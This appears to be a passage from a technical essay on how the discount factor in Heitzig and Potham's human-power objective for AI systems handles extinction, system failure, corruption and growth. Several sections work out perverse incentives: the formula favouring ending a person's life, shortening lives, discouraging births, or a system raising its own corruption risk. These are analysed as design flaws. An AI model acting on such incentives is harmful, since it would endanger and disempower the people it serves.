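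According to Page's *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (1982), those who discount later generations' utilities defend the practice as a condition of efficiency, not as a principle of justice. An objective built on power is closer to the idea of justice as opportunity in Page's title, but it does not automatically satisfy Sen.

Such an objective counts money only where it helps people attain more goals, so wealth alone cannot make up for a loss of control. However, a gain in one kind of control can make up for a loss of another. Heitzig and Potham's formula weights all goals equally, so someone who loses the ability to overrule an AI system but gains ten new leisure options has more bits of power than before. If Sen is right, that exchange is suspect too, and no value of γ_r would prevent it.

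Heitzig and Potham protect a minimum of control among people alive at the same time, since at ξ = 1 one person's gain can't make up for the loss of an equally powerful person's only bit. They connect this strong protection with the idea of minimal individual rights. With η = 1 and no discounting, the same protection applies to a single person's power across any two years.

Discounting removes the protection of minimal rights from later people. At 1 per cent a year, raising one person from one bit of power to two today offsets someone else's loss of their last bit in 69 years. If the loss comes in 500 years, a gain of about a hundredth of a bit today is enough. A designer who accepts minimal rights when comparing people therefore has a reason to keep γ_r at or very near 1.

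### A person's own later power

In the main version of the objective, γ_r discounts both a living person's future control and the control of people not yet born. Suppose the carpenter is 30 years old. At 1 per cent a year, her control at 60 has a weight of 0.74, and so does the control that someone born in the meantime has in that same year. These two discounts need different justifications. If the carpenter would rather have help now than a program that benefits her later, she is the one who loses the later benefit. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to go along with her preference, at least if she understands what she is giving up. That reason does not apply to the person not yet born, who has not agreed to the discount.

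Heitzig and Potham's alternative version first combines each person's power over time, using a separate discount factor for each person. A designer could use this factor to reflect the carpenter's impatience. But the formula counts steps from the present for everyone, so a factor below 1 for someone not yet born would also discount their control for the years that pass before their birth. A designer could avoid this by starting each future person's discounting at birth.

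Discounting a person's own later power at 2 per cent a year, but not discounting between people, can make the system reverse its plans. Today's plan for the year in which the carpenter turns 60 gives her control a weight of 0.55 and that of a person born that year a weight of 1. When the year arrives, both have a weight of 1, so the system would abandon its plan, a reversal that T5 forbids. Counting everybody's years from birth would avoid the reversal, but it would discriminate by age, giving the carpenter at 60 a weight of 0.30 and the newborn a weight of 1. The conflict disappears if the system uses a zero rate in both cases. It could still respect the carpenter's wish for help now by treating it as an instruction about her own affairs.

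### When the chooser belongs to no generation

The argument for equal weight does not depend on who is choosing, so it applies to an AI system as much as to a parliament. The worry about excessive sacrifice also applies, because present people would bear the burden. It may even be stronger here, since an AI system could impose a sacrifice that they never agreed to.

A parent may favour her children because they are hers, but an AI system has no children, so the argument from kinship does not apply to it directly. It could at most act on other people's partiality, as a lawyer acts for a client, and it would then be bound by the limits on what those people may do for their own families. A system meant to serve everyone, including people not yet born, has no particular group whose partiality it could act on. Lloyd's view might apply more widely, because it depends only on the time between a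 choice and its effects, but it would apply to an AI system only if the system were the kind of agent that has duties.

Arrow suggests another form of partiality, in which each generation gives full weight to itself and a lower but equal weight to all later ones. If the lower weight is one half, the first generation weights the second and third equally, but the second gives the third only half the weight it gives itself. No generation can bind the next, so each decides how much to save by predicting what its successors will do. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this game in 1968. According to Arrow, the resulting pattern of saving looks roughly as if people discounted at a constant rate, although no generation does so. He takes this as a foundation for positive pure time preference.

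The inference is weak for an AI system because the pattern arises only when control over saving passes from one generation to the next. A single system that remained in operation could carry out the first generation's plan, but it would have to overrule the second generation. It could instead follow the wishes of whichever generation was alive, but then its plans would keep changing. With a constant γ_r below 1, it would reproduce the outcome of the game, which matches no generation's own view of how much weight later people should get.

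## Discounting for the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control

The arguments against pure time preference do not rule out discounting by the hazard rate. Sidgwick himself accepted that later people may never exist. An AI system that invests for the people of 2500 achieves nothing for them if humanity dies out in 2400. But the right size of this discount depends on the actual risk, which an AI system may be able to change.

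### Discounting by the chance of survival

In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari showed that, for a consumer without insurance, a yearly risk of death affects plans exactly as extra impatience would, because someone who may die before next year has a reason to spend more now. The same reasoning applies to humanity. If the probability of extinction is p in each year, humanity survives to year n with probability (1 − p)^n, so a cost or benefit in year n that depends on its survival has an expected value of (1 − p)^n times its full value.

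Many people who reject pure time preference still accept a hazard rate. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* sets out the standard framework, which ranks courses of action by their expected value. Someone who uses it can hold that a given amount of power matters equally in every year and still multiply its value by the chance that anyone will be alive to have it. This discount would fall to zero if the risk of extinction did.

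The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, gives the best-known figure. It rejects pure time preference but uses a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year for the possibility of extinction. That rate implies a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century, which is a high probability to assume if extinction is the only reason for discounting. Expert estimates of extinction risk vary widely.

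Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the British government's formula for its discount rate as r = δ + L + μg, where δ is pure time preference, L is the risk of catastrophe and μg is the growth term. Separating δ from L is useful because evidence about pandemics or asteroids can change L but not δ.

Designers can check a proposed rate by working out the extinction risk it implies. If extinction is the only reason for a rate of 1 per cent a year, the designer must believe that humanity has a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a century. At 3 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. In the carpenter's example, assistance scored higher only when γ_r was below 2/3, so extinction risk alone would justify such a low γ_r only if the risk exceeded one third a year.

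### When the risk can go into the discount factor

Suppose humanity dies out with probability p after each step, and let γ₀ be the discount factor for pure time preference alone. Let c_n be the expected disempowerment cost at step n if people are still there, and let K be the total discounted cost that the designer assigns to everything after extinction. With ρ = 1, the expected cost of a plan is:

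Σ [γ₀(1 − p)]^n c_n + γ₀pK / (1 − γ₀(1 − p))

The first term covers the steps that people live to see, and the second covers the aftermath. If the system can change neither p nor K, the second term is the same for every plan, so plans rank as if there were no extinction risk and the discount factor were γ_r = γ₀(1 − p). With no pure time preference (γ₀ = 1) and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, γ_r is 0.999.

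This shortcut fails if ρ is not 1. The system then raises each history's whole sum to a power before averaging, so the survival probabilities no longer multiply the individual costs. The shortcut also fails if extinction is more likely when people have more power, for instance because they have more destructive technology.

A designer who removes the risk of extinction from the world model must also lower γ_h, the discount factor on delayed goals, to γ_h(1 − p), where p is the risk per time step. People can't attain a goal after they die out, so a model that includes extinction already lowers their capability to attain distant goals. At a risk of 1 per cent a year and ζ = 2, leaving γ_h unchanged would make a goal 20 years away add about 50 per cent more to a person's power than it should.

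Moving a fixed risk from the world model into the discount factor doesn't change how plans rank, but it does change the odds that the soft choice rule picks the better one. Suppose γ₀ is 0.999, p is 1 per cent a year and η is 1, and compare a plan that gives people 3 bits of power every year with one that gives them 2. If the risk is in the discount factor, the total costs are 11.4 and 22.7, and at β_r = 5 the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the better plan. If the risk stays in the world model and extinction adds a cost of 1 at every later step, both totals rise by 909 and the odds fall to 1.06 to 1. Restoring the 32 to 1 odds would take a β_r of about 280. A designer who knows that the system can't affect a risk therefore has a practical reason to put it in γ_r.

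### Risks that the AI system can change

A capable AI system could probably affect the risk of extinction by helping to detect new pathogens or by making them easier to build. The aftermath term then differs between plans, so their ranking depends on K.

The simplest case is a world in which the cost is c at every step for as long as people survive. The expected total is:

D = (c + γ₀pK) / (1 − γ₀(1 − p))

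Differentiating with respect to p shows that a lower risk reduces D only if K is greater than c/(1 − γ₀), the total discounted penalty for living at the present level of power forever. The system therefore has a reason to prevent extinction only if the designer penalizes extinction more than endless survival.

The table gives an example with an aggregate power of 2 bits, so c is 1/4. γ₀ is again 0.999, p is 1 per cent a year and η is 1. For one year, the system can either raise power to 4 bits, which lowers the expected cost by 0.19, or halve that year's extinction risk.

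| Treatment of extinction | Change in expected cost from halving the risk | Plan that ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| In the world model, with a cost of 1 at every later step | −0.34 | Halving the risk |
| The same, and again in the discount factor | −0.18 | Raising power |
| In the discount factor only | 0 | Raising power |
| In the world model, with a cost of 1 at a single step | +0.11 | Raising power |

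If the risk is only in the discount factor, the system plans as if extinction could not happen, so it assigns no value to preventing it. A designer who adds extinction back to the world model must also remove it from γ_r. Otherwise the risk is counted twice, and the effective factor becomes γ₀(1 − p)². With a risk of 1 per cent a year and no pure time preference, double counting reduces the weight of power in 100 years from 37 per cent to 13 per cent. In the example, it halves the apparent benefit of a safer year, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

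Even the correct treatment only weakly influences a system that uses the soft choice rule. The two plans differ by only 0.15 in an expected total of about 932, so at β_r = 5 the system would choose between them almost at random. To avoid such risks reliably, it would need a separate rule, such as a limit on the extinction risk any action may add.

### How an ended history scores

In the last row of the table, a safer year makes the score worse. That row scores histories as Heitzig and Potham (2026) do. Every history ends, and the formula for L adds nothing after the last state. By axiom T4, a last state of unlimited power adds nothing either. A history that stops therefore scores exactly as if people had unlimited power from then on, whether it stops because the modelled period is over or because everyone has died.

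Neither of their papers contains the following calculation, but it follows from the 2026 formula. It uses settings that Heitzig and Potham chose for their 2025 gridworld: η = 1.1, ξ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99. Consider one person who can surely attain any of ten goals at every step:

- The cost per step is 10^(−1.1), or about 0.079.
- Living on like this forever costs 0.079/0.01, or about 7.9.
- Extinction, counted once at zero bits, costs 1.

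Ending the person's life scores almost exactly 3 bits better. At β_r = 5, the system would favour ending it by about 32,000 to 1. If extinction instead carries a penalty of 1 at every later step, the penalties total 100, and the system would favour survival by about 316,000 to 1.

The same problem arises over a finite future, where the person will die eventually and the system can only delay this. One more step of life adds a cost of 0.079, while postponing the final cost of 1 by one step saves only 0.01, so the formula favours ending the person's life immediately over any finite delay. With these settings, the formula favours delay only if the person has at least 66 sure options.

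Raising γ_r makes this worse. At γ_r = 0.999, delay saves only 0.001 and the person would need 534 options. If extinction counts only once, a higher γ_r strengthens the case for ending human life, even if the designer raised it to protect people in the far future.

The remedy is to make extinction an absorbing state with a cost at every later step. Heitzig and Potham do this in some of their examples. In their model of a pill that causes a permanent coma, the coma costs 1 at each later step, and their models of a button that destroys the AI system also use a state that never ends. The 2026 paper's general framework excludes such states, although its proof about the destroy button relies on one. A designer who wants to stay within the finite setting could instead give extinction a single large cost, here anything above 7.9.

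The right penalty for the absorbing state is less clear with more than one person. With 1,000 people at 8 bits each, η = ξ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, survival has a penalty of 1,000/256, or about 3.9, per step, for a discounted total of about 391.

| Treatment of the dead | Cost per step after extinction | Total cost | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave the sum over people | 0 | 0 | Extinction |
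| Extinction counts as zero aggregate power | 1 | 100 | Extinction |
| They stay in the sum with zero bits each | 1,000 | 100,000 | Survival |

If the dead are dropped from the sum, extinction leaves it empty and aggregate power becomes infinite. Setting aggregate power to zero after extinction avoids that result but still favours extinction whenever the living have negative aggregate power. For eight billion people at ξ = 1, aggregate power is positive only if they have more than about 33 bits each on average, even when power is spread equally. Only keeping the dead in the sum reliably makes survival score better than extinction. This also fits the formula best, because Heitzig and Potham sum over a fixed set of humans. But they also count any goal that already holds as attained, so a dead person would still have one bit of power if exactly two of their goals held. A designer would have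 to exclude such cases.

The standard economic framework takes population as given, as Greaves points out, so using it doesn't commit anyone to a view on how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. This works when the risk of extinction is fixed, because every plan then has the same chance of leaving nobody alive. If the AI system can change the risk, its objective has to specify how bad an empty world is, and economics offers little help with that. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings but do not resolve them.

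### When people survive without control

People could also survive but permanently lose control over their lives, for instance under a lasting dictatorship or after AI systems took over most important decisions. If the AI system could affect neither this risk nor what came after, the mathematics would be the same as for extinction, and a yearly risk q would multiply the discount factor by 1 − q.

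The moral reason for the discount is much weaker for a lasting loss of control than for extinction, which leaves nobody whose control could matter. After a loss of control, billions of people may still be alive, with as strong a claim to run their own lives as anyone today. They have less power, which the disempowerment cost already includes.

The AI system would also very likely influence this risk. Heitzig and Potham start from the concern that automated decision making could gradually disempower people, so the system may be one of the causes. If a designer expects a 2 per cent chance of lasting disempowerment each year and builds it into γ_r, power in 100 years keeps only 13 per cent of its weight, which gives the system less reason to prevent that disempowerment.

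The power people keep after a loss of control also matters. At η = ξ = 1, a regime that leaves each person one reliable choice has half the disempowerment cost of one that leaves them none. An AI system might be able to secure that choice in advance, through legal rights or independent courts. It can weigh such measures only if its world model includes life after the loss of control, with different levels of power for different outcomes.

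### A person's death

Individual deaths are far more common than extinction, but they do not justify discounting human power as a whole, because new people are born. If a designer derived γ_r from a remaining lifespan of 50 years, the discount rate would be about 2 per cent a year, and power a century from now would have a weight of 13 per cent. At the Stern Review's rate, the weight would be 90 per cent.

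A person's own risk of death does belong in the discount factor in the variant where Heitzig and Potham first combine each person's power over time, since that factor could reflect the person's life expectancy. If the yearly risk of death is constant and a person can expect E more years, counting the present one, the factor is 1 − 1/E. It is 0.98 for the carpenter if she can expect 50 more years and 0.90 for a customer who can expect ten.

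Death rates rise with age, so a constant factor misrepresents the risk of death. At 0.98, the carpenter's power ten years from now has a weight of only 82 per cent, although most 30-year-olds are very likely to reach 40. Her power at 110 still has a weight of 20 per cent, although she is very unlikely to live that long. Survival probabilities from a life table would be more accurate.

A more serious problem is that this variant adds up costs over a life, so it can assign more lifetime power to a person who will die sooner. Suppose the carpenter and her customer, who is expected to die sooner, both have one bit of power every year, with η = ρ = 1. Her expected total cost is 25 and his is 5, which gives her a lifetime power of −4.6 bits and him one of −2.3. If the system could influence lifespans and updated each person's factor accordingly, it could raise its score by shortening lives. Dividing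 each person's total by their expected number of years would make their lifetime power equal, but then a longer life would bring no benefit.

The main version of the objective has a similar problem if people leave the sum when they die. With ξ = 1, one person with zero bits and another with one bit give a sum of 1.5 and an aggregate power of −0.58 bits. If the person with zero bits dies, the sum falls to 0.5 and aggregate power rises to 1 bit. Keeping the dead in the sum forever prevents this, but they would soon add more to the sum than the living do. In a population of 1,000 with lifespans of 80 years, about 12 people die each year. The system could then keep the sum lower by discouraging births. A compromise would be to keep each dead person in the sum, at zero bits, only for the years they would otherwise have lived.

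### Failure of the AI system

If the AI system stops working, human power continues, but people who rely on the system have less of it. This risk therefore has to stay in the world model. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a probability δ per step that the system stops acting, either temporarily or permanently. They require δ to be greater than 1 − γ_r, and expect this to discourage policies that make people too dependent on the system.

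The paper does not explain the threshold, but it has a natural interpretation. If failure is permanent and δ equals 1 − γ_r, about half of the total discounted weight falls on steps after the failure. If δ is higher, most of the weight falls on those steps, so the power people would have without the system becomes the larger part of the score.

Suppose the carpenter can attain eight goals a year while the system runs her accounts and orders, but only two if it fails. If the system instead teaches her to manage on her own, she can attain four goals a year whether or not it is running. At γ_r = 0.99 and η = 1, teaching her scores higher if the yearly risk of permanent failure is above about 0.5 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's threshold is 1 per cent, so their rule would favour teaching her.

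If the designer put the failure risk into γ_r instead, the system would ignore everything after its own failure. It would compare a loss of 1/8 a year with one of 1/4 and keep her dependent, no matter how likely it was to fail. The risk of failure should lead the system to prepare her for its absence, but in γ_r it would only make the system give less weight to the future.

Heitzig and Potham also consider a system that might become corrupt and start working against human power. They would add a small chance of permanent corruption at each step, reverse the sign of P in corrupt states, and reverse the sign of L when the system enters one. The original system should then prefer actions that leave people with power even after it has turned against them.

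Reversing L has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. In its recursion, if aggregate power stays constant, a corrupt future adds only (1 − γ_r)² times as much cost as a normal future with the same human power, or one ten-thousandth as much at γ_r = 0.99. Protecting people after corruption would then have almost no effect on the score, and a system that could influence its own risk of corruption might even have a reason to increase it. Multiplying every step's cost by 1 − γ_r before summing removes the discrepancy when power is constant.

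### Uncertain hazards

Nobody knows the true risk of extinction, and discounting at the average of the possible rates gives the far future too little weight. One has to average the probabilities of survival instead, which produces a discount rate that declines over time. The economist Martin Weitzman made the same argument about uncertain interest rates in 1998, and Greaves calls it "celebrated".

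Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent a year. The average rate is 0.505 per cent.

| Years from now | Weight at the average rate | Average of the two survival probabilities | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 68% | 0.39% |
| 500 | 8% | 48% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 45% | 0.08% |

If the risk is high, humanity will almost certainly be gone in 1,000 years, so nearly all of its chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that the risk is low. Over longer horizons, the equivalent rate therefore falls towards the lowest rate the designer considers possible.

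No single value of γ_r can reproduce this pattern. A designer could instead keep both possible risks in the world model and let the system update their probabilities as time passes. After 500 years of survival, for example, the low risk would have a probability of more than 99 per cent. The system's original plan would already have allowed for this evidence, so its preferences between later years would not reverse. They could reverse if the system restarted the same declining schedule every year, because it would apply a high rate to the near future each time, however long humanity had survived.

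## Discounting because extra power is worth less to people who already have more

Expected growth often makes up most of an economist's discount rate. *Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) gives an example with a pure rate of 1 per cent, a curvature of 1.5 and consumption growth of 2.5 per cent a year. The discount rate is then 4.75 per cent, of which growth contributes 3.75 points. Extra power, like extra money, may be worth less to people who already have more. One more bit probably matters less to the carpenter when she can already attain hundreds of goals than when she can attain only two.

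### The Ramsey rule in bits

Heitzig and Potham don't apply the Ramsey rule to power, but the calculation follows from their disempowerment cost. A year with aggregate power P has the value −2^(−ηP), so a small gain in power adds value at the rate η ln 2 × 2^(−ηP) per bit. If P grows by b bits a year, that rate falls by the same percentage every year, which gives:

discount rate for an extra bit = −ln γ_r + η × b × ln 2

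The first term is the yearly rate the designer sets through γ_r, and the second is the growth term. In their 2025 gridworld, Heitzig and Potham set η to 1.1. Unlike γ_r, η does not depend on the length of a step, so the same value applies to yearly steps. If people gain 0.1 bits a year, which for one person means attainable goals double every ten years, the growth term is about 7.6 per cent a year. If they lose 0.1 bits a year, it is about −7.6 per cent, and an extra bit is worth more the later it arrives.

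The argument therefore supports discounting only if people are gaining power. Even a slow loss of power can outweigh an ordinary discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99 per year and η = 1.1, the overall discount rate is negative if people lose power faster than one bit every 76 years.

Negative discount rates are a standard result in economics. Hoel and Sterner point out that the Ramsey rule gives a negative rate if consumption declines in the long run and pure time preference is close enough to zero. In their example, the rate is negative if consumption shrinks by more than 0.67 per cent a year. In the 2026 formula, individual power can't fall below zero, so someone with three bits can lose 0.1 bits a year for only 30 years. After that, an extra bit is very valuable to them, but its value stops rising.

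### Who has less and who comes first

The growth term differs from time preference, though both give less weight to later power when people are gaining it. Heitzig and Potham note that the effect of η does not depend on the order of events. Suppose the carpenter has one bit in one year and three in another, with η = 1 and γ_r = 1. A second bit in the poor year lowers the cost by 1/4, while a fourth bit in the rich year lowers it by 1/16. An extra bit therefore counts for more in the poor year, whether that year comes first or second. Pure time preference gives more weight to the earlier year, even if it is the rich one.

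A designer can choose η by deciding how many years of gains would make up for one year of loss. Suppose people have equal power in every year, and they lose one bit in one of those years. Under the formula, they would have to gain one bit in each of 2^η other years to make up for it.

| Years of gain that offset one year of loss | η | Growth term if people gain 0.1 bits a year | Growth term if they lose 0.1 bits a year |
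|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.5% | −3.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.9% | −6.9% |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.6% | −7.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.9% | −13.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 20.8% | −20.8% |

A high η protects people in years when they have little power. If power is growing, those are the early years, so a designer who wants strong protection must also accept that the system will give much less weight to gains in people's power later on.

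The 2026 paper allows any η above zero, but the 2025 paper requires η to be greater than 1, and one of its examples shows why. Two people live through two years. In the first history, one person has one bit and the other has two, and they swap in the second year. In the second history, both have one bit in the first year and two bits in the second. Heitzig and Potham want the system to prefer the first history, because power is spread more evenly over time. With ξ = η = γ_r = 1, both histories have a total penalty of 1.5, because each person's penalty for each year is simply added up. Values of η above 1 add a further penalty for years in which many people are weak at once, so at η = 1.1 the totals are 1.457 and 1.467, and the first history is narrowly preferred.

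### Why the growth term does not belong in γ_r

L already accounts for growth through η, so a designer who also lowers γ_r because of growth counts it twice. This could change what the system does for the carpenter. Under the investment plan, she has one bit this year and three next year. At η = 1, an extra bit next year would be worth a quarter of an extra bit now, so a designer might set γ_r to 1/4. The costs are then 0.375 for assistance and 0.531 for investment, so the system helps her now. With γ_r = 1, it builds the program instead.

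Under the assistance plan, her power falls from two bits to one, and the same reasoning would give a γ_r of 2. No single factor fits both plans, because the growth rate depends on which plan the system chooses. Similarly, Hoel and Sterner argue that the discount rate in climate policy depends on how the economy develops, so analysts shouldn't fix it independently.

The error grows over longer periods. If η is 1.1 and the designer expects people to gain 0.1 bits a year, adding the growth term to γ_r lowers γ_r to about 0.927. If that forecast is right, an extra bit in 50 years gets 0.05 per cent of the weight of one now, instead of the correct 2.2 per cent. If people lose 0.1 bits a year instead, the lower γ_r cancels the extra weight the system would otherwise give to helping people after they have lost power.

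Someone who compares projects by the bits they add each year, without calculating L, still needs the growth term in the discount rate, because a plain sum of bits leaves out how much power people already have.

### Whether people will gain or lose power

Heitzig and Potham give no estimate of b. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect a loss. It argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state to the point of existential catastrophe. This could happen through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", even if no AI system is hostile and no single breakthrough occurs.

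In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how this would happen in each area. AI systems replace workers and take over economic decisions, so people matter less to the economy. AI-generated content reshapes culture, possibly by exploiting human weaknesses. A state run by AI becomes effective but leaves citizens no way to take part. Changes in one area reinforce changes in the others, and the process becomes practically irreversible.

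Jedlička thinks the forecast is unlikely to come true in this form. He objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the loss worse and leaves out how people would resist it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and push back when they feel their freedom shrinking. He argues that the history of technology contains many such responses, and that a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition would be unusual.

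This is a good reason not to extrapolate a steady loss, but a weaker reason to expect a gain, since Jedlička also thinks AI could provoke major social conflict, which may itself cost people power. He concludes that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, which makes b more uncertain without making it positive. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid the loss, but only with substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

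L also might not capture the loss they describe. Someone could gain many private options while losing influence over the economy and the state. If the designer's list of goals contains mostly private ones, measured power could rise throughout a gradual disempowerment, keeping the growth term positive.

### When the direction is uncertain

A designer who is unsure whether people will gain or lose power can't just use the average forecast. Suppose someone starts with five bits and has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 bits a year and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.1. On average they gain 0.08 bits a year, which at η = 1.1 gives a growth term of 6.1 per cent. But if they lose 0.1 bits a year for 50 years, they end up with none, and an extra bit is then worth 45 times as much as today. With ρ = 1, the formula averages the value of the extra bit over both futures.

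| Years from now | Rate with a 10% chance of loss | Rate with a 1% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| 29 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 50 | −3.0% | 1.5% |

With a 10 per cent chance of loss, the rate is negative beyond 29 years. The long-run rate could therefore be negative even if Jedlička's objection is largely right. The rate would stay positive for 50 years only if the objection lowered the chance of loss to a few per cent or less.

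*Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy, because future growth is uncertain and climate policies bring greater returns in scenarios where the climate turns out badly. Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the rate from a social welfare objective rather than the market. This approach suits human power, which has no market rate.

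Their point about returns affects which investment to choose. An enforceable right to have a person review an AI system's decisions might be most useful if people were losing control, so it deserves an even lower discount rate than the table gives. A tool that works only while people are still in charge would help them only in the good future, where the value of an extra bit falls by the full 7.6 per cent a year.

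Fleurbaey and Zuber also argue for a low rate if the poorest people are the most vulnerable to climate change. An earlier version of their paper holds that the long-run rate should focus on the worst-case scenario for the most disadvantaged populations. Heitzig and Potham's objective produces a similar effect, because the least powerful people dominate aggregate power. Suppose two people have two bits each, and over ten years one rises to four bits while the other falls to one. Their average rises from 2 to 2.5 bits, but at ξ = 1 aggregate power falls from 1 bit to 0.83. With η = 1.1 and no time preference, the rates are:

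- about −7.0 per cent a year for a small gain in power that goes to the person who lost a bit
- about 13.7 per cent a year for the same gain if it goes to the person who gained two

A single growth rate for humanity would hide this difference.

### Whether each further bit really is worth less

In the calculations so far, η has been positive, so each further bit is worth less than the one before. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 5 lists three possible forms for the value of a step, and only one of them has this property. The table covers one person with ξ = 1 who can attain N goals with certainty and gains 0.1 bits a year, with no time preference.

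| Form | Value of N goals | Discount rate for an extra bit | Discount rate for an extra goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative exponential, η = 1.1 | −N^(−1.1) | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| Linear | log₂ N | 0% | 6.9% |
| Positive exponential, η = −1 | N | −6.9% | 0% |

The rate depends on the unit of power as well as on the form. An extra bit doubles the number of goals someone can attain, so it adds more goals for someone who can already attain many. A designer can hold that a single extra goal matters less to people who can already attain many and still reject any growth term in bits. The linear form is consistent with both positions, because it gives every doubling of goals the same value.

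Heitzig and Potham choose the negative exponential so that the system evens out power over time. That goal for the system's behavior isn't evidence that people value a second doubling of their options less than the first, so a designer who rejects the goal has no separate reason to accept the growth term.

Some kinds of control do not come in degrees. The carpenter either can or cannot overrule the system that runs her accounts. If she loses that ability, it is hard to see why being able to make more kinds of furniture should make the loss matter less. But the formula treats overruling the system as one goal among many. At η = 1, losing one of eight goals raises the penalty by 1/56, and losing one of 64 raises it by 1/4,032. If her goals double every ten years, she goes from eight to 64 in 30 years, and the same loss then counts 1/72 as much.

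A designer could instead give full value to any year in which a person has an essential ability and none to a year in which she lacks it. The Ramsey rule's discount for growth would then not apply, because there is no extra amount of the ability whose value could decline. Her other gains would give no reason to discount the ability, so only time preference and hazards could justify a rate above zero. This fits Sen's view that wealth does not make up for a loss of liberty. But it would be a poor rule for power in general, because it gives no value to anything beyond the essential abilities.

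### Control that nothing else can replace

Hoel and Sterner's model handles cases between these two extremes. It has two goods, ordinary consumption and environmental quality, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If consumption grows faster than environmental quality, the environment becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises each year by the difference between the two growth rates, divided by σ. To value future environmental damage, an analyst subtracts this yearly rise from the discount rate.

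In their main example, consumption grows by 2.5 per cent a year, environmental quality stays constant and σ is 0.5. The price of environmental quality then rises by 5 per cent a year, which almost exactly offsets the discount rate. Over a century, the combined rate averages 0.12 per cent, compared with 4.75 per cent under the ordinary Ramsey rule. If substitution is easier, with σ at 1.5, the combined rate is 2.94 per cent.

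The same formula can be applied to power by treating private options as consumption and control over shared decisions as the environment. Suppose private options double every ten years, options for control stay constant, and control initially accounts for 10 per cent of the total value. With η = 1.1 and no time preference, the discount rate for an extra option for control is:

| How well private options replace control | Rate at the start | Rate in the long run |
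|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 0.6% | 0% |

Heitzig and Potham's formula corresponds to the first row, because it adds up all attainable goals regardless of kind. If private options are a poor substitute for control, future control needs a much lower discount rate than future power in general. If options for control shrank by 1 per cent a year, the long-run rate in the last row would be −2.1 per cent, even though people's private options kept multiplying.

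The result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Hoel and Sterner illustrate scarcity with British house prices, which between 1993 and 2004 rose by 17.8 per cent a year in crowded Greater London and by 11.5 per cent a year in Scotland. There are no comparable prices for the ability to overrule an AI system or change a government, so a designer would have to choose σ by judgement.

Treating control separately would also make the choice of γ_r matter less. *An Even Sterner Review* argues similarly that, for climate change, rising relative prices for scarce goods can justify the Stern Review's conclusions without its low discount rate. A designer who kept some time preference could likewise protect future control by using an objective that treats it as hard to replace.

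The designer would not need a second discount factor for this. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people could also combine kinds of control, with each kind taking the place of one person. At ξ = 1, this gives an elasticity of exactly 0.5, and a gain in leisure options could no longer offset the loss of an equally large set of political options. The change would break their neutrality axiom, which allows individual power to depend only on how attainable goals are, not on what they are. Someone would also have to decide which goals count as control, and Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to avoid such judgements about meaning.

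## When the AI system helps now and when it invests for later power

The carpenter's choice between assistance and investment covered only two years. Many investments take much longer to pay off, and their benefits can last indefinitely. Heitzig and Potham do not calculate how long their system would make people wait for such benefits. The calculations below use a simple model that is based on their formula but does not appear in either of their papers.

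In the model, people's present level of power has a disempowerment cost of c at every step. Helping adds a bits of power from now on. Investing adds nothing for n steps and then adds b bits permanently. Both plans are certain to work, the future has no end, and ρ is 1.

### Waiting for a fixed gain

A gain of a bits multiplies the cost of a step by 2^(−ηa). The first n steps carry a share 1 − γ_r^n of the total weight, and all later steps together carry the remaining γ_r^n. The discounted totals are therefore:

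Helping: c × 2^(−ηa) / (1 − γ_r)

Investing: c × [1 − γ_r^n (1 − 2^(−ηb))] / (1 − γ_r)

Investing has the lower total when:

γ_r^n > (1 − 2^(−ηa)) / (1 − 2^(−ηb))

The threshold does not depend on the starting cost c, so it is the same for people who have a lot of power and people who have little.

Suppose the carpenter can attain two goals a year. The system can either raise this to four now or spend ten years on a project that then raises it to 16. Here a is 1, b is 3 and n is 10. With η = 1, investing is better if γ_r is above about 0.946, which corresponds to a discount rate of 5.6 per cent a year. With β_r = 5, the soft choice rule would give odds of 79 to 1 for investing at γ_r = 0.99, and about 5 to 1 for helping now at γ_r = 0.9.

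A bigger payoff b hardly changes the threshold, which never falls below about 0.933, or 6.9 per cent a year. Even unlimited power can at most reduce the cost of every step after the wait to zero, while helping now halves the cost of every step, including the first ten. Investing can therefore be better only if the steps after the wait carry more than half of the total weight, which means that the wait must be shorter than the half-life.

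The result is very different if value is linear in bits, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms T1 to T3 and T5 to T8 also allow. Helping is then worth a/(1 − γ_r) and investing γ_r^n b/(1 − γ_r), so investing is worth more when γ_r^n is greater than a/b. For the carpenter's project, the threshold for γ_r is about 0.896, and it falls toward zero as b grows. A large enough promised gain could lead even a very impatient system to leave her without help for ten years.

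The table gives the longest wait, in steps, that the system would accept instead of adding one bit now.

| γ_r | Curved value (η = 1), gain of 3 bits | Curved value, gain of 30 bits | Linear value, gain of 3 bits | Linear value, gain of 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 56 | 69 | 109 | 338 |
| 0.999 | 559 | 693 | 1,098 | 3,400 |

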